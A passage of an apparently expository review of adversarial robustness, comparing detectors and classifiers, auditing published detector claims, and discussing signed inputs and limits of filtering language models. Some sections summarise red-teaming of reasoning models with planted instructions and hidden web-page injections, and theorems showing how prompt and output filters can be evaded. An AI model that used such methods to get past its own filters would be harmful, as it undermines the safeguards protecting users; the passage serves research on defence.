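Purification helped only the three classifiers that had little or no robustness without it. The largest gain raised robust accuracy from 0 to 33.7 per cent, still far below that of adversarially trained models. For the other four, purification made no difference or lowered robust accuracy by 1 to 5.5 points. The measured robust accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them.

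One of the two remaining defences adds a layer designed to pull disturbed internal values back to a stable state. One of its inventors' tests was misleading because it used images that AutoAttack had produced against the original classifier. AutoAttack returns the unaltered photograph when it fails to fool a model, and it often failed against this robust classifier, so most of the test images contained no attack. The defence appeared to raise robust accuracy from 53.9 to 60.9 per cent in this test, but when Croce and colleagues attacked every image, accuracy was 52.2 per cent, slightly below the classifier's accuracy without the defence.

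An exhaustive search might still succeed where purification failed. Purification searches gradually, so it can stop before it reaches the best image in the ball. Its score may also rate some altered images as natural. An attacker who knows the procedure can then pick a starting image from which the search ends in the wrong class. Tramèr's theorem rules this out only for a detector that withstands every attack at twice the radius, and there is no evidence that detectors based on these scores come close to that.

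This exposes a weakness in the argument that extra computation does not help. Researchers have tried it only without a strong detector, which may be what would make it useful. Tramèr's comparison is a good reason to doubt any particular claim of strong detection, but it does not show that a strong detector must come with a fast robust classifier.

Extra computation at inference provably improves robustness in some settings. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. It can guarantee that this label stays the same for every image within a certain Euclidean distance of the original. Gluch and colleagues also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that a defender that computes after seeing the input can beat every fixed model of limited size on an artificial task with many valid answers.

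### Language models that reason for longer

Experiments with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give some support to the idea that more computation time can make a model more robust. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how much computation two such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used on each question. They did not train the models against the attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two marks. The attacker wrote that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

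Some attacks used many examples of a model obeying the attacker. Others used a second language model that could learn from up to 25 failed attempts. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the attacker hid instructions in a web page.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of computation, without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took them 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. When the researchers reused prompts that had worked at other levels, 36 per cent succeeded at the lowest level and 19 per cent at the highest.

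Longer reasoning did not always help. When the rule was ambiguous, as with requests for information that has both harmful and harmless uses, the attacker could usually find an acceptable-looking wording within a few attempts, however much computation the model used. Some prompts made o1-mini cut its reasoning short, which left it easier to fool. The models also sometimes got stuck in unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest level of computation, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 per cent of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. An attacker who could set the model's internal input values directly, with no limit on their size, succeeded almost every time.

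In the arithmetic test, the attacker adds text but leaves the original problem intact, so the model can answer correctly by following the instruction to ignore the added text. Longer reasoning gives it more chances to notice and apply that instruction. By contrast, a classifier that receives an altered photograph has to work out the label from the altered pixels, because it doesn't have the original.

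Gains on images were smaller. Zaremba and colleagues tested an image-processing version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16 colour steps to fool Google's Bard. According to McDonald and colleagues, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46 to 39 per cent. An attack designed for o1 rather than Bard would probably have succeeded more often. The 2024 paper *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* points out that many attacks improve with more computation, so an experiment that holds the attacker's computation fixed supports only limited conclusions.

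Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of the work with 12 openly available models. They set the length of each model's reasoning, from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), by stopping it or telling it to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 per cent of planted instructions at the shortest length and 75 per cent at the longest. Its success at protecting a secret in its instructions rose from about 60 to 80 per cent. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

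The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that attackers could read the reasoning and counted any harmful content in it as a failure. On planted instructions, the robustness of another model fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000. Longer reasoning can hurt because each token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is at least p per token, a chain of L tokens does so with probability at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 1/10,000, this is about 1 per cent at 100 tokens and 80 per cent at 16,000. Exposed reasoning helps an attacker who wants a password, which does harm wherever it appears, more than one who wants to change the final answer.

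McDonald and colleagues asked why reasoning helped so little on images. They suspected that a model can use extra computation only if its training has prepared it for something like the altered input. They tested this on the photographs designed to fool Bard, with 200 altered images and their 200 originals. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, once directly and once after reasoning. FARE and Delta2 are versions of LLaVA whose developers had used adversarial training, lightly for FARE and heavily for Delta2. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

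| Model | Original, direct | Original, reasoning | Altered, direct | Altered, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama 90B | 63.5 | 68.5 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 57.0 | 67.5 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

(The two large models chose among 1,000 answers and the others among 30, so their scores are not directly comparable.)

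McDonald and colleagues emphasise that only the two adversarially trained models, FARE and Delta2, improved significantly on the altered images. However, reasoning did not narrow the gap in accuracy between original and altered images for any model. FARE gained 9.5 points on both sets, so its gap stayed at 5.5 points, and Delta2 had no gap to close. In the three models without adversarial training, the gap grew by 4.5 to 6 points, though with 200 images some of this could be chance. Reasoning made the models better at recognising objects, but how much of that improvement carried over to altered images depended on their training.

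They also ran attacks tailored to the three smaller models and repeated a defensive instruction in the prompt as a crude way of adding computation. Against changes of up to 64 colour steps, five repetitions raised the number of attack steps needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA. With a limit of 16 colour steps, the number also rose for FARE, from 18.8 to 27.2. These figures measure the attacker's effort rather than robust accuracy, and an attacker can often run a few dozen more steps.

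For images, the experiments support Tramèr's view that nobody knows how to use extra computation at inference to make classifiers much more robust. But they test only modest amounts of extra computation. A few thousand tokens of reasoning take far less computation than searching every image in a ball around the input, and none of these models had a strong detector to guide such a search.

### The argument from human vision

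Tramèr's argument from human vision would rule out a separation between detection and classification in which no fast program can classify robustly, but only at perturbation radii where people are robust.

In a small test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered by up to 8 colour steps to fool their best network. They estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90 per cent. In the remaining 10 per cent or so, the altered image no longer fitted its original label. They call such images invalid and argue that benchmarks should exclude them. Tramèr's definition of robust risk keeps the original label, so by his measure people make errors on these images. If the correct label were whatever people see in the altered image, human vision would be perfectly robust by definition, which would make the argument from human vision circular.

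The 90 per cent figure may also overstate human robustness. The attacker searched for alterations that fooled a network, and might have fooled people more often by searching for alterations that fool people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that such alterations exist, including experiments in which small changes to high-resolution photographs misled people, especially when the attacker had developed the changes against a robust network.

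They also cite a finding that images altered to fool ordinary networks fool people only if shown briefly, so extra processing seems to help human vision against some attacks. It helps less against images designed to fool robust networks, which people may still misidentify given more time.

Because the comparison halves the radius, a detector that works at 8 colour steps should be compared with how well people do at 4. People should do at least as well at 4 steps as at 8, so the argument from human vision is reasonably strong for small alterations. One of the detectors Tramèr examined is claimed to work at 26 steps. For the argument to apply to that detector, people would have to do well at 13 steps, which a test at 8 cannot establish.

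Even at small radii, fast learning algorithms might be unable to find the robust classifier, though Degwekar and colleagues consider this unlikely for natural tasks. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with current methods would need about 10³⁰ operations to match human robustness on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited training images. That is roughly a billion times the computation used for their best model, and would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years. A better training method could need far less computation.

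## What published detectors have shown when tested

If altered photographs are much easier to detect than to classify, some published detector might already show it. It would withstand attacks of radius ε on a larger share of images than any fast classifier can at ε/2. By 2022, many detectors appeared to do this. Tramèr compared 14 of them, published between 2017 and 2021, with the best classifiers of the time.

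### The audit

The comparison requires each detector's accuracy with detection, which is one minus its robust risk with detection. Few papers reported this figure, but some gave a pair of error rates from which Tramèr could bound it. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of natural images that the detector rejects, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Together with the share of natural images that the model mislabels, they give

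R_adv-det^ε(f) ≤ FPR + FNR + clean error.

The bound holds because the detector can fail on an image in only three ways: it mislabels the original, rejects the original, or accepts a mislabelled copy. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues mislabels 5 per cent of natural CIFAR-10 images, rejects up to 20 per cent, and misses up to 19 per cent of attacks within a Euclidean distance of 4. These add up to 44 per cent, so the claimed accuracy with detection is at least 56 per cent. It may be higher, because the sum counts an image twice if the detector makes two kinds of error on it.

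Tramèr then looked up the best robust accuracy reported for any classifier at half the detector's radius, because his Theorem 4 would turn the detector into a slow classifier with at least the detector's robust accuracy at that smaller radius. For CIFAR-10 he used a classifier trained without extra images, which keeps the comparison fair because the conversion needs no data beyond the detector's own.

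The table gives his results as percentages. The ℓ∞ radii are in colour steps, except for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Metric | Detector's radius | Detector's claim (at least) | Best classifier at half the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 98 | 94 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 4.2 | 99 | 72 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 1.7 | 90 | 66 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.7 | 43 | 36 |
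| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 4.0 | 56 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 4 steps | 96 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8 steps | 66 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 20 steps | 81 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 26 steps | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 1.0 | 67 | 54 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2 steps | 68 | 55 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 2 steps | 30 | 55 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 10 steps | 76 | 30 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 26 steps | 7 | 5 |

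The 14 detectors take up 16 rows because two of them appear under two datasets. The claim exceeds the best classifier's result in 14 rows, which cover 12 of the detectors. The exceptions are the claims of 66 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent on ImageNet. These two detectors pass the audit because their claims are modest, but passing does not confirm the claims.

Tramèr says the 12 claims imply robustness far beyond the best known, but the margins vary widely. Eight of the claims exceed the classifier's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Three exceed it by less than 10 points, and a slightly better classifier would remove the discrepancy.

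Miller and colleagues claimed in 2019 that their detector reached 75 per cent accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 2.9, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, would shift each one by about 13 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. For 10,000 test images, the claim would mean that the detector labels at least 7,500 originals correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy of those images within the radius.

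Theorem 4 implies that this detector would give a slow classifier that correctly classifies at least 7,500 of the 10,000 images under attacks with a radius of up to 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at that radius correctly classified only 3,000.

The claim of 74 per cent on MNIST, also by Raghuram and colleagues, fails because its radius of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker can therefore often replace a handwritten 4 with a genuine handwritten 9. A detector that works on natural images has to accept the 9 and label it "9", which counts as an error because the original was a 4. Extra computation can't help, because the replacement is itself a natural image. In Raghuram and colleagues' own tests, the detector missed at most 5 per cent of attacks adapted to it, so even an adapted attack can be far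 from the worst case.

### False claims or a separation

If a detector's claimed performance is far above the best classifier's, either the claim is false or the detector does something that no fast classifier can do, which would be a separation between efficient detection and efficient classification. Attacking the detector is the way to find out which explanation is right.

Many such detectors failed once attackers adapted to them, including all ten that Carlini and Wagner tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The inventors of most detectors in the audit had shown only that their detectors caught certain fixed attacks, and had assumed that they would catch others. The audit could have raised doubts about these claims before anyone broke the detectors, using only the inventors' published figures.

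An efficient detector could still exist despite these failures, and a single one that works would be enough for a separation. Theorem 4 applies only to detectors that work at radius ε, so it implies nothing about classifiers at ε/2 when a detector fails at ε. The ratio of 12 in 14 is also not an estimate for detectors in general, because Tramèr chose papers partly because their figures were easy to convert.

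The standard of comparison also changes as classifiers improve. The claim for one detector in the table was 68 per cent on ImageNet at 2 steps, when the best classifier Tramèr used had 55 per cent at 1 step. The large ImageNet classifier that Zaremba and colleagues cite has 71 per cent at 4 steps, so the detector's claim would no longer look surprising. But that classifier had far more training data, and the detector's claim may still be false.

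### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks. A certificate is a proof that no alteration of an image within the radius can make the model fail. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate. The model's true robust accuracy cannot be lower than its certified accuracy, whatever attack someone later invents.

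Tramèr compared a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021 with a certified classifier that Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, both for CIFAR-10. The detector has 37 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 8 colour steps, and the classifier has 39 per cent at half that radius. The detector has 32 per cent at 16 steps, and the classifier has 33 per cent at 8. Tramèr takes this as support for his view that, with current methods, a detector gains little beyond about a factor of two in radius.

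A detector that accepts only images the classifier can certify would be fast if the certificates are quick to compute. It would have 39 per cent certified accuracy at 8 steps, slightly more than the purpose-built detector, but would label only 39 per cent of natural images correctly.

The certified comparison has more reliable figures, but Tramèr considers it less informative about computation because exhaustive checking could probably certify many more images than fast methods do.

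In his own figures, the best classifier at 4 steps has 79 per cent accuracy under attack, about twice the best certified accuracy of 39 per cent. If most of that robustness is real, an exhaustive check could certify it. By Theorem 4, a fast detector with 60 per cent certified accuracy at 8 steps would imply a slow classifier with 60 per cent at 4 steps, better than Zhang and colleagues' classifier. But an exhaustive check of an ordinary robust classifier might already achieve as much. The detector's certified accuracy would have to exceed about 79 per cent to suggest that detection is easier than classification.

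As Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, fast certification programs compute only a bound on the worst case within the radius. This bound can be too loose to certify a robust network. Adversarially trained networks are especially hard to certify, although they are usually more accurate and withstand attacks better.

Melis and colleagues try to combine the strengths of both kinds of training. They first train a "teacher" network on altered images, then train a second network to give the same outputs on altered images as the teacher gives on the originals. While training the second network, they also tighten a bound on its outputs, which they compute quickly by passing a range of possible values through each layer. They report the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several standard tests. Copying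 the teacher's outputs instead of its internal features raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points.

This progress is in classifiers. Updating Tramèr's pairs would also require a new certified detector at twice the radius, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) observes that certification research has concentrated on classifiers. So it is unclear whether certified detectors have improved as quickly as certified classifiers since 2021.

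*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Euclidean distance as 78.1 per cent at a radius of 0.141. A detector that accepts only certified images would therefore have the same accuracy at 0.282, again exactly twice the radius. That is only about a tenth of the 2.9 that Miller and colleagues claimed for a similar accuracy. The paper also notes that the program that issues certificates may contain errors. It presents a certifier whose code has been formally proved correct, but the 78.1 per cent figure comes from a program without such a proof.

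### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers do not report the figures needed for the audit. *USAD* (2026) measures how often a test detects that a set of 50 CIFAR-10 images contains some altered by a 4-step attack. Theorem 4 requires the detection rate for single images, which a success rate on sets of 50 does not show. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) evaluates a CIFAR-10 detector on 1,800 altered images, 200 from each of nine attack algorithms. A detector can score much higher on a fixed collection like this than against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

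By contrast, *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports every term of Tramèr's bound. Its system pairs an ordinary classifier with a second network, the verifier, which is trained on attacks designed to fool both. It rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label too low a probability. In the tests, the attacker knows both networks and the rejection rule, and may change each colour value by up to 8 steps.

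On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabels 7.0 per cent of natural images, the system rejects 5.6 per cent, and 57.2 per cent of the attacks that fool the classifier also get past the verifier. These figures add up to an upper bound of 69.8 per cent on the robust risk, so accuracy with detection is at least 30.2 per cent. The implied slow classifier would have an accuracy of about 30 per cent at 4 steps, far below the 79 per cent in Tramèr's table. The same calculation gives 35 per cent for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 18 per cent for STL-10, another set of object photographs.

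The bound counts some images twice, but this cannot explain the low figure. If the attack can fool the undefended classifier on nearly every image, the classifier is correct but the attacker can get past the verifier on about 53 per cent of all images. The classifier mislabels another 7 per cent, which leaves at most about 40 per cent. The true figure may be lower still, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far assigned the attacker a particular wrong label for each image, and letting it choose any wrong label would make the attack easier.

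Any classifier that withstands 8 steps also counts as a detector at 8 steps, even though it never rejects an input. The CIFAR-10 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 74 per cent accuracy at 8 steps, is therefore a much stronger detector than the verifier system, although its training took far more images and computation. A new detector has to beat this figure to show any advantage from rejection.

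Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested an attack with a Euclidean radius of 3, close to the 2.9 in Miller and colleagues' claim. On CIFAR-10, 95.6 per cent of the altered images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. They had trained the verifier only on ℓ∞ attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well a detector designed for Euclidean attacks could do. But it does show that a detector can miss most of the images that fool the classifier when the attacker uses a kind of change the detector wasn't trained on.

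### A detector with a secret key

Kaul and colleagues report much higher figures for a detector that uses a secret key. The detector makes a second version of each image by rounding every colour value up or down to a neighbouring prime number, with a secret bit for each value setting the direction. For example, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then measures the image's position among reference images twice, once using a neural network's internal features and once using the rounded values. An attack should shift the position based on the network's features much more than the one based on the rounded values, and the detector checks for this mismatch.

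The detector caught 96.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images altered by AutoAttack at 8 steps. In a test with equal numbers of natural and altered images, the whole system handled 94.1 per cent correctly, so it must have accepted and correctly labelled about 91.6 per cent of the natural ones. Subtracting the 3.4 per cent of attacks it missed gives an accuracy with detection of at least 88.2 per cent.

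By Theorem 4, this implies a slow classifier that scores about 88 per cent at 4 steps, compared with 79 per cent for the best classifier in Tramèr's table. Classifiers have improved since he compiled it, so the gap may now be smaller. The 88 per cent figure also relies on a test using a fixed attack that was not adapted to the detector, a weakness shared by most of the claims in the audit.

Kaul and colleagues also tested attackers who know how the detector works but not its secret bits. Detection fell to between 84 and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images. Their description of these attacks restricts colour values to a permitted range but gives no radius, the limit on how far an attacker may move an image from the original. Without a radius, there is no definite classifier to compare the detector with.

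Even if the radius was 8 steps and the system did as well on natural images as in the AutoAttack test, the result would not point to a separation. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the detection rate was 86.7 per cent when the attacker knew none of the key. If this is the share of altered images that the detector caught, its accuracy with detection is at least 78 per cent. If it is the overall accuracy on equal numbers of natural and altered images, accuracy with detection is at least about 66 per cent. Neither lower bound exceeds the 79 per cent that a fast classifier had already reached at 4 steps.

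The guarantees that the paper calls provable differ from the certificates above. Its theorems state that, under certain assumptions about the network and the reference images, natural and altered images will probably produce different mismatches. For a fixed key, this probability is over randomly chosen images and perturbations. An attacker does not choose perturbations at random, so the theorems, unlike a certificate, do not rule out a harmful alteration near a particular image.

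A secret key may make harmful alterations harder for an attacker to find, but those alterations still exist, and robust risk with detection counts all of them. The relevant test for Theorem 4 is therefore the one in which the attacker knows the whole key. The detection rate in that test was 55.2 per cent, which Kaul and colleagues describe as close to chance.

This detector depends on a secret key, and its protection weakens as parts of the key leak. Its detection rate fell from 86.7 per cent to 81.2 per cent when the attacker knew a quarter of the key, 76.2 per cent at half, and 65.3 per cent at three quarters. By contrast, a detector that checks digital signatures withstands computationally bounded attackers even when they know everything it uses.

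A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who knows three quarters of the key's bits still has 768 left to guess, too many to try every combination. The attacks still got past the detector much more often than before. Evading the detector evidently does not require recovering the key, and these results give no evidence that it requires solving any other hard problem.

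## What a separation would mean for systems that reject inputs

Suppose a fast detector for photographs worked at a radius of 8 colour steps, while no fast classifier worked even at a radius of 4. An attacker could no longer make a system with this detector mislabel a photograph, but could still make it refuse one.

An attacker can force a refusal by changing as little as one bit. The linear-code detector rejects any word that fails a parity check, so one flipped bit is enough. On signed inputs, changing one bit of the signature almost always has the same effect. Robust risk with detection doesn't count these refusals as failures, so a detector can have a perfect score while an attacker stops the system from answering anything.

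A defender can make forced refusals harder by correcting small errors before rejecting anything. In the earlier example with codewords of 4,000 bits, Prange's method corrects 40 flips in about 100,000 guesses. If the system corrects words with up to 40 flips and rejects the rest, an attacker needs at least 41 flips to force a refusal. However, this lowers the system's safe radius from 857 flips to 817, because an attacker then only has to get within 40 flips of a codeword with a different label.

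### When a weaker classifier is the better choice

Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejection cost r, where r is less than 1, and let p be the share of inputs that an attacker alters. A detector mislabels a share e of natural inputs and rejects a share s. The attacker can get a wrong label on a share w of the altered inputs and forces a rejection on all the others. The detector's expected loss per input is

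L = (1 − p)(e + s·r) + p(w + (1 − w)·r).

A classifier that always answers, with risk e′ and robust risk w′, has an expected loss of (1 − p)e′ + p·w′.

In the linear-code task, the detector never mislabels anything, while a fast learned classifier is wrong on about half of the attacked inputs. If the attacker alters a share p of inputs and a rejection is r times as bad as an error, the expected loss is p·r for the detector and about p/2 for the classifier. The detector is therefore the better choice only if a rejection is less than half as bad as an error, whatever the value of p.

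On most tasks, both systems also make mistakes on natural inputs. Suppose a wrong label costs $100, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of natural inputs and 30 per cent of attacked ones. The detector mislabels 3 per cent of natural inputs and rejects another 5 per cent. It mislabels 5 per cent of attacked inputs. The table gives the average loss per input.

| Cost of a rejection | Detector, natural | Detector, attacked | Classifier, natural | Classifier, attacked | Cheaper system |
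|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4.00 | $24.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 | Detector |
| $30 | $4.50 | $33.50 | $5.00 | $30.00 | Detector, if attackers alter less than 12.5 per cent of inputs |
| $40 | $5.00 | $43.00 | $5.00 | $30.00 | Classifier, if there are any attacks |

The classifier makes six times as many errors under attack, yet it is the cheaper system when a rejection costs $40.

The share of attacked inputs also depends on which system the defender chooses. A fraudster who alters cheques gains nothing when a bank's software rejects them, and may give up. Someone who wants to disrupt the bank has more reason to attack a detector than a classifier.

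An attack can also increase the work of reviewing rejected images. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, its detector rejects 5 per cent of natural images, and one person can review 2,000 rejected images a day. The service needs 25 reviewers. If an attacker alters a tenth of the images so that the detector rejects 95 per cent of them, the service needs 70 reviewers.

Some systems must act before a rejected input can be reviewed. In the traffic-sign example of Garg and colleagues, the program has to act on every sign, so a rejection can only trigger a default action such as braking. If braking in fast traffic is as dangerous as misreading the sign, r is 1, and the detector does worse than a classifier that guesses. The program could instead pick a label whenever the detector rejects, but that would make it a fast classifier, and every fast classifier has a high robust risk on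 a task with a computational separation.

### Charging for needless rejections

Chen and colleagues count rejections of slightly altered inputs as errors, but they also propose a penalty that shrinks gradually as the alteration grows. Under this "ramp" loss, rejecting an input altered by a distance z counts as (1 − z/ε)^t of an error, where ε is the radius and t sets how quickly the penalty falls. With t = 2, a rejection counts as 0.56 of an error at a quarter of the radius and 0.25 at half. The attacker picks the alteration that gives the defender the highest loss.

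Detectors differ greatly under these penalties. On MNIST, with attacks of up to 0.3 per pixel, the detector CCAT has a loss of 0.168 if the only rejections that count as errors are those of unaltered images. If rejections of images altered by up to a tenth of that limit also count, its loss rises to 1.000, the maximum. The loss of Chen and colleagues' detector, which rejects images close to its classifier's decision boundary, rises only from 0.039 to 0.040. On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 colour steps, CCAT's loss rises from 0.723 to 1.000, while the better version of their detector stays at 0.429.

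Under the ramp loss with t = 2, the detector does worse on MNIST than a robust classifier that rejects only when its confidence is low. The detector's loss is at least 0.130, and the classifier's is at least 0.075. Altered digits are often still easy to classify, so rejecting many of them is unnecessary.

The separations based on codes and signatures no longer hold when rejecting a slightly altered input counts fully as an error, so they are useful only where such rejections do little harm.

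### Judging claims about strong detectors

A separation would also weaken the reasoning behind Tramèr's audit. A strong detector implies that a slow classifier exists, but if there were a separation for classifying photographs, every fast classifier could still be much worse than that slow one. A claim of strong detection would then be weaker evidence that the detector is broken.

Some objections to detectors do not depend on computation, so a separation would not weaken them. No detector can withstand an attacker who can replace a genuine 4 with a genuine 9, and a shortage of training data limits detectors as well as classifiers. If image classifiers are weak mainly because they have too little data, as Tramèr suspects, a detector trained on the same images should not be much stronger.

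A separation would help the inventor of a detector only if classifiers fail for lack of computation. The inventor could support that claim by naming a hard problem that a fast classifier would have to solve, such as decoding a random linear code. Nobody has done so for detectors based on simple statistical tests, so Tramèr's doubts about them would still largely apply.

His theorem implies much less about a detector claimed to withstand only polynomial-time attackers, because such a detector need not imply even a slow classifier. But Garg and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks such a detector can prove it by playing their security game in public, provided that fast programs can train the model and generate natural inputs. If the inventor claims a risk of 5 per cent and an attacker wins 40 of 100 rounds, luck is not a plausible explanation, so the claim is false. A long series of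 failed attacks, however, doesn't prove that the detector is secure.

### Signed photographs and sensor readings

Digital signatures already offer a fast way to detect tampering outside machine learning. Several manufacturers sell cameras that sign photographs under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The camera computes a short digest of the image and signs it together with details of how it took the picture. Editing software can add signed records of later changes.

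These systems are simpler than the construction by Garg and colleagues, which attaches a new verification key to every input. A camera maker can have its keys certified, so people who check pictures know which keys to trust. An attacker cannot replace a trusted key by altering the picture, so security does not depend on limiting how many bits the attacker changes. The attacker would have to forge a signature whether they altered one pixel or replaced the whole image.

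A car or factory that relies on signed sensor readings also has to check that each reading is new. Otherwise, an attacker could record a signed reading and resend it later. Including a time or a counter in the signed data prevents this, as in Micali and colleagues' method for sending messages.

A valid signature shows only that the data have not changed since someone with the signing key signed them. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, or photographs a screen showing a fake picture, the camera signs a misleading image. The detector accepts it and returns whatever label its classifier gives. The classifier itself therefore has to be robust to changes made before capture.

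Attackers can also steal signing keys. In 2011 the security company ElcomSoft extracted the key from a Nikon camera without breaking the signature scheme. It used the key to sign altered photographs, which Nikon's software accepted as genuine.

Signature checks can also reject genuine pictures. Websites often compress and resize pictures, which invalidates the original signature, and most pictures online never had one. A newspaper can treat a valid signature as evidence that a picture is genuine, but a missing signature is little evidence of tampering. Rejecting everything unsigned is practical only in a closed system, such as a car that reads its own cameras, where every genuine input has a signature.

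### Language models and the limits of filtering

Developers of language models use input filters to block harmful prompts and output filters to block harmful answers. Tramèr's theorem does not apply to these filters. A user who wants a forbidden answer can write any prompt, so there is no perturbation radius to halve. Many prompts also have more than one good answer, so there is no single correct label for a classifier to recover.

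*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two defences without assuming a perturbation radius. In both, a defender publishes a model and an attacker responds with a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender has to flag the batch if the published model makes too many errors on it. In mitigation, the defender may instead compute new answers.

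For classification, they prove that a defender who can detect adversarial inputs can also mitigate them, and vice versa, with little extra computation. For example, a defender who can mitigate can detect by comparing the new labels with the published model's and flagging the batch if many differ. This is compatible with the separations from codes and signatures, because a defender who mitigates may still flag inputs, whereas a robust classifier must always answer.

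Comparing two models' answers doesn't work as a detection method when a prompt has many good answers. Two good models will usually answer differently, so the defender would flag almost everything. Under strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a text-generation task on which no other detection method works either. A defender who trained on K examples can mitigate attacks on this task, meaning still produce good answers, with about √K new examples, but cannot detect the attacks even if the number of new examples is any fixed power of K.

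Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on input filters. Take any program that generates a wide variety of harmless prompts. Their Theorem 1 states that there is a language model, and a second program about as fast as the first, with two properties:

- The second program's prompts can make the model produce harmful answers.
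- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it requires a set, much larger amount of computation.

The theorem shows that some language model has this weakness, but existing models may not. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that attacks cryptographers once considered artificial later caused real losses. The theorem also covers only filters that are much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and developers would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. They drop the restriction in two further theorems, which rule out every polynomial-time filter but assume that the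 model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

Output filters have the advantage of reading what the model wrote, but Ball and colleagues prove that they can fail too, even if they run for longer than the model. For every language model there is another, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard but look the same as the first model's to any efficient filter. The filter has no access to this standard, which is constructed as part of the proof. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise from the text. Their theorem matters for answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients.

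### What deployed filters refuse and cost

Published results for deployed filters mostly concern harms that a reader can recognise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters for Anthropic's Claude language models, one that checks prompts and one that checks answers, in this case for information about chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model.

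*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the same company that uses less computation. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal values, screens every exchange. About 5.5 per cent of exchanges go on to a second language model, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic for a month and compared it with three others. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

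| System | Computation (older filters = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

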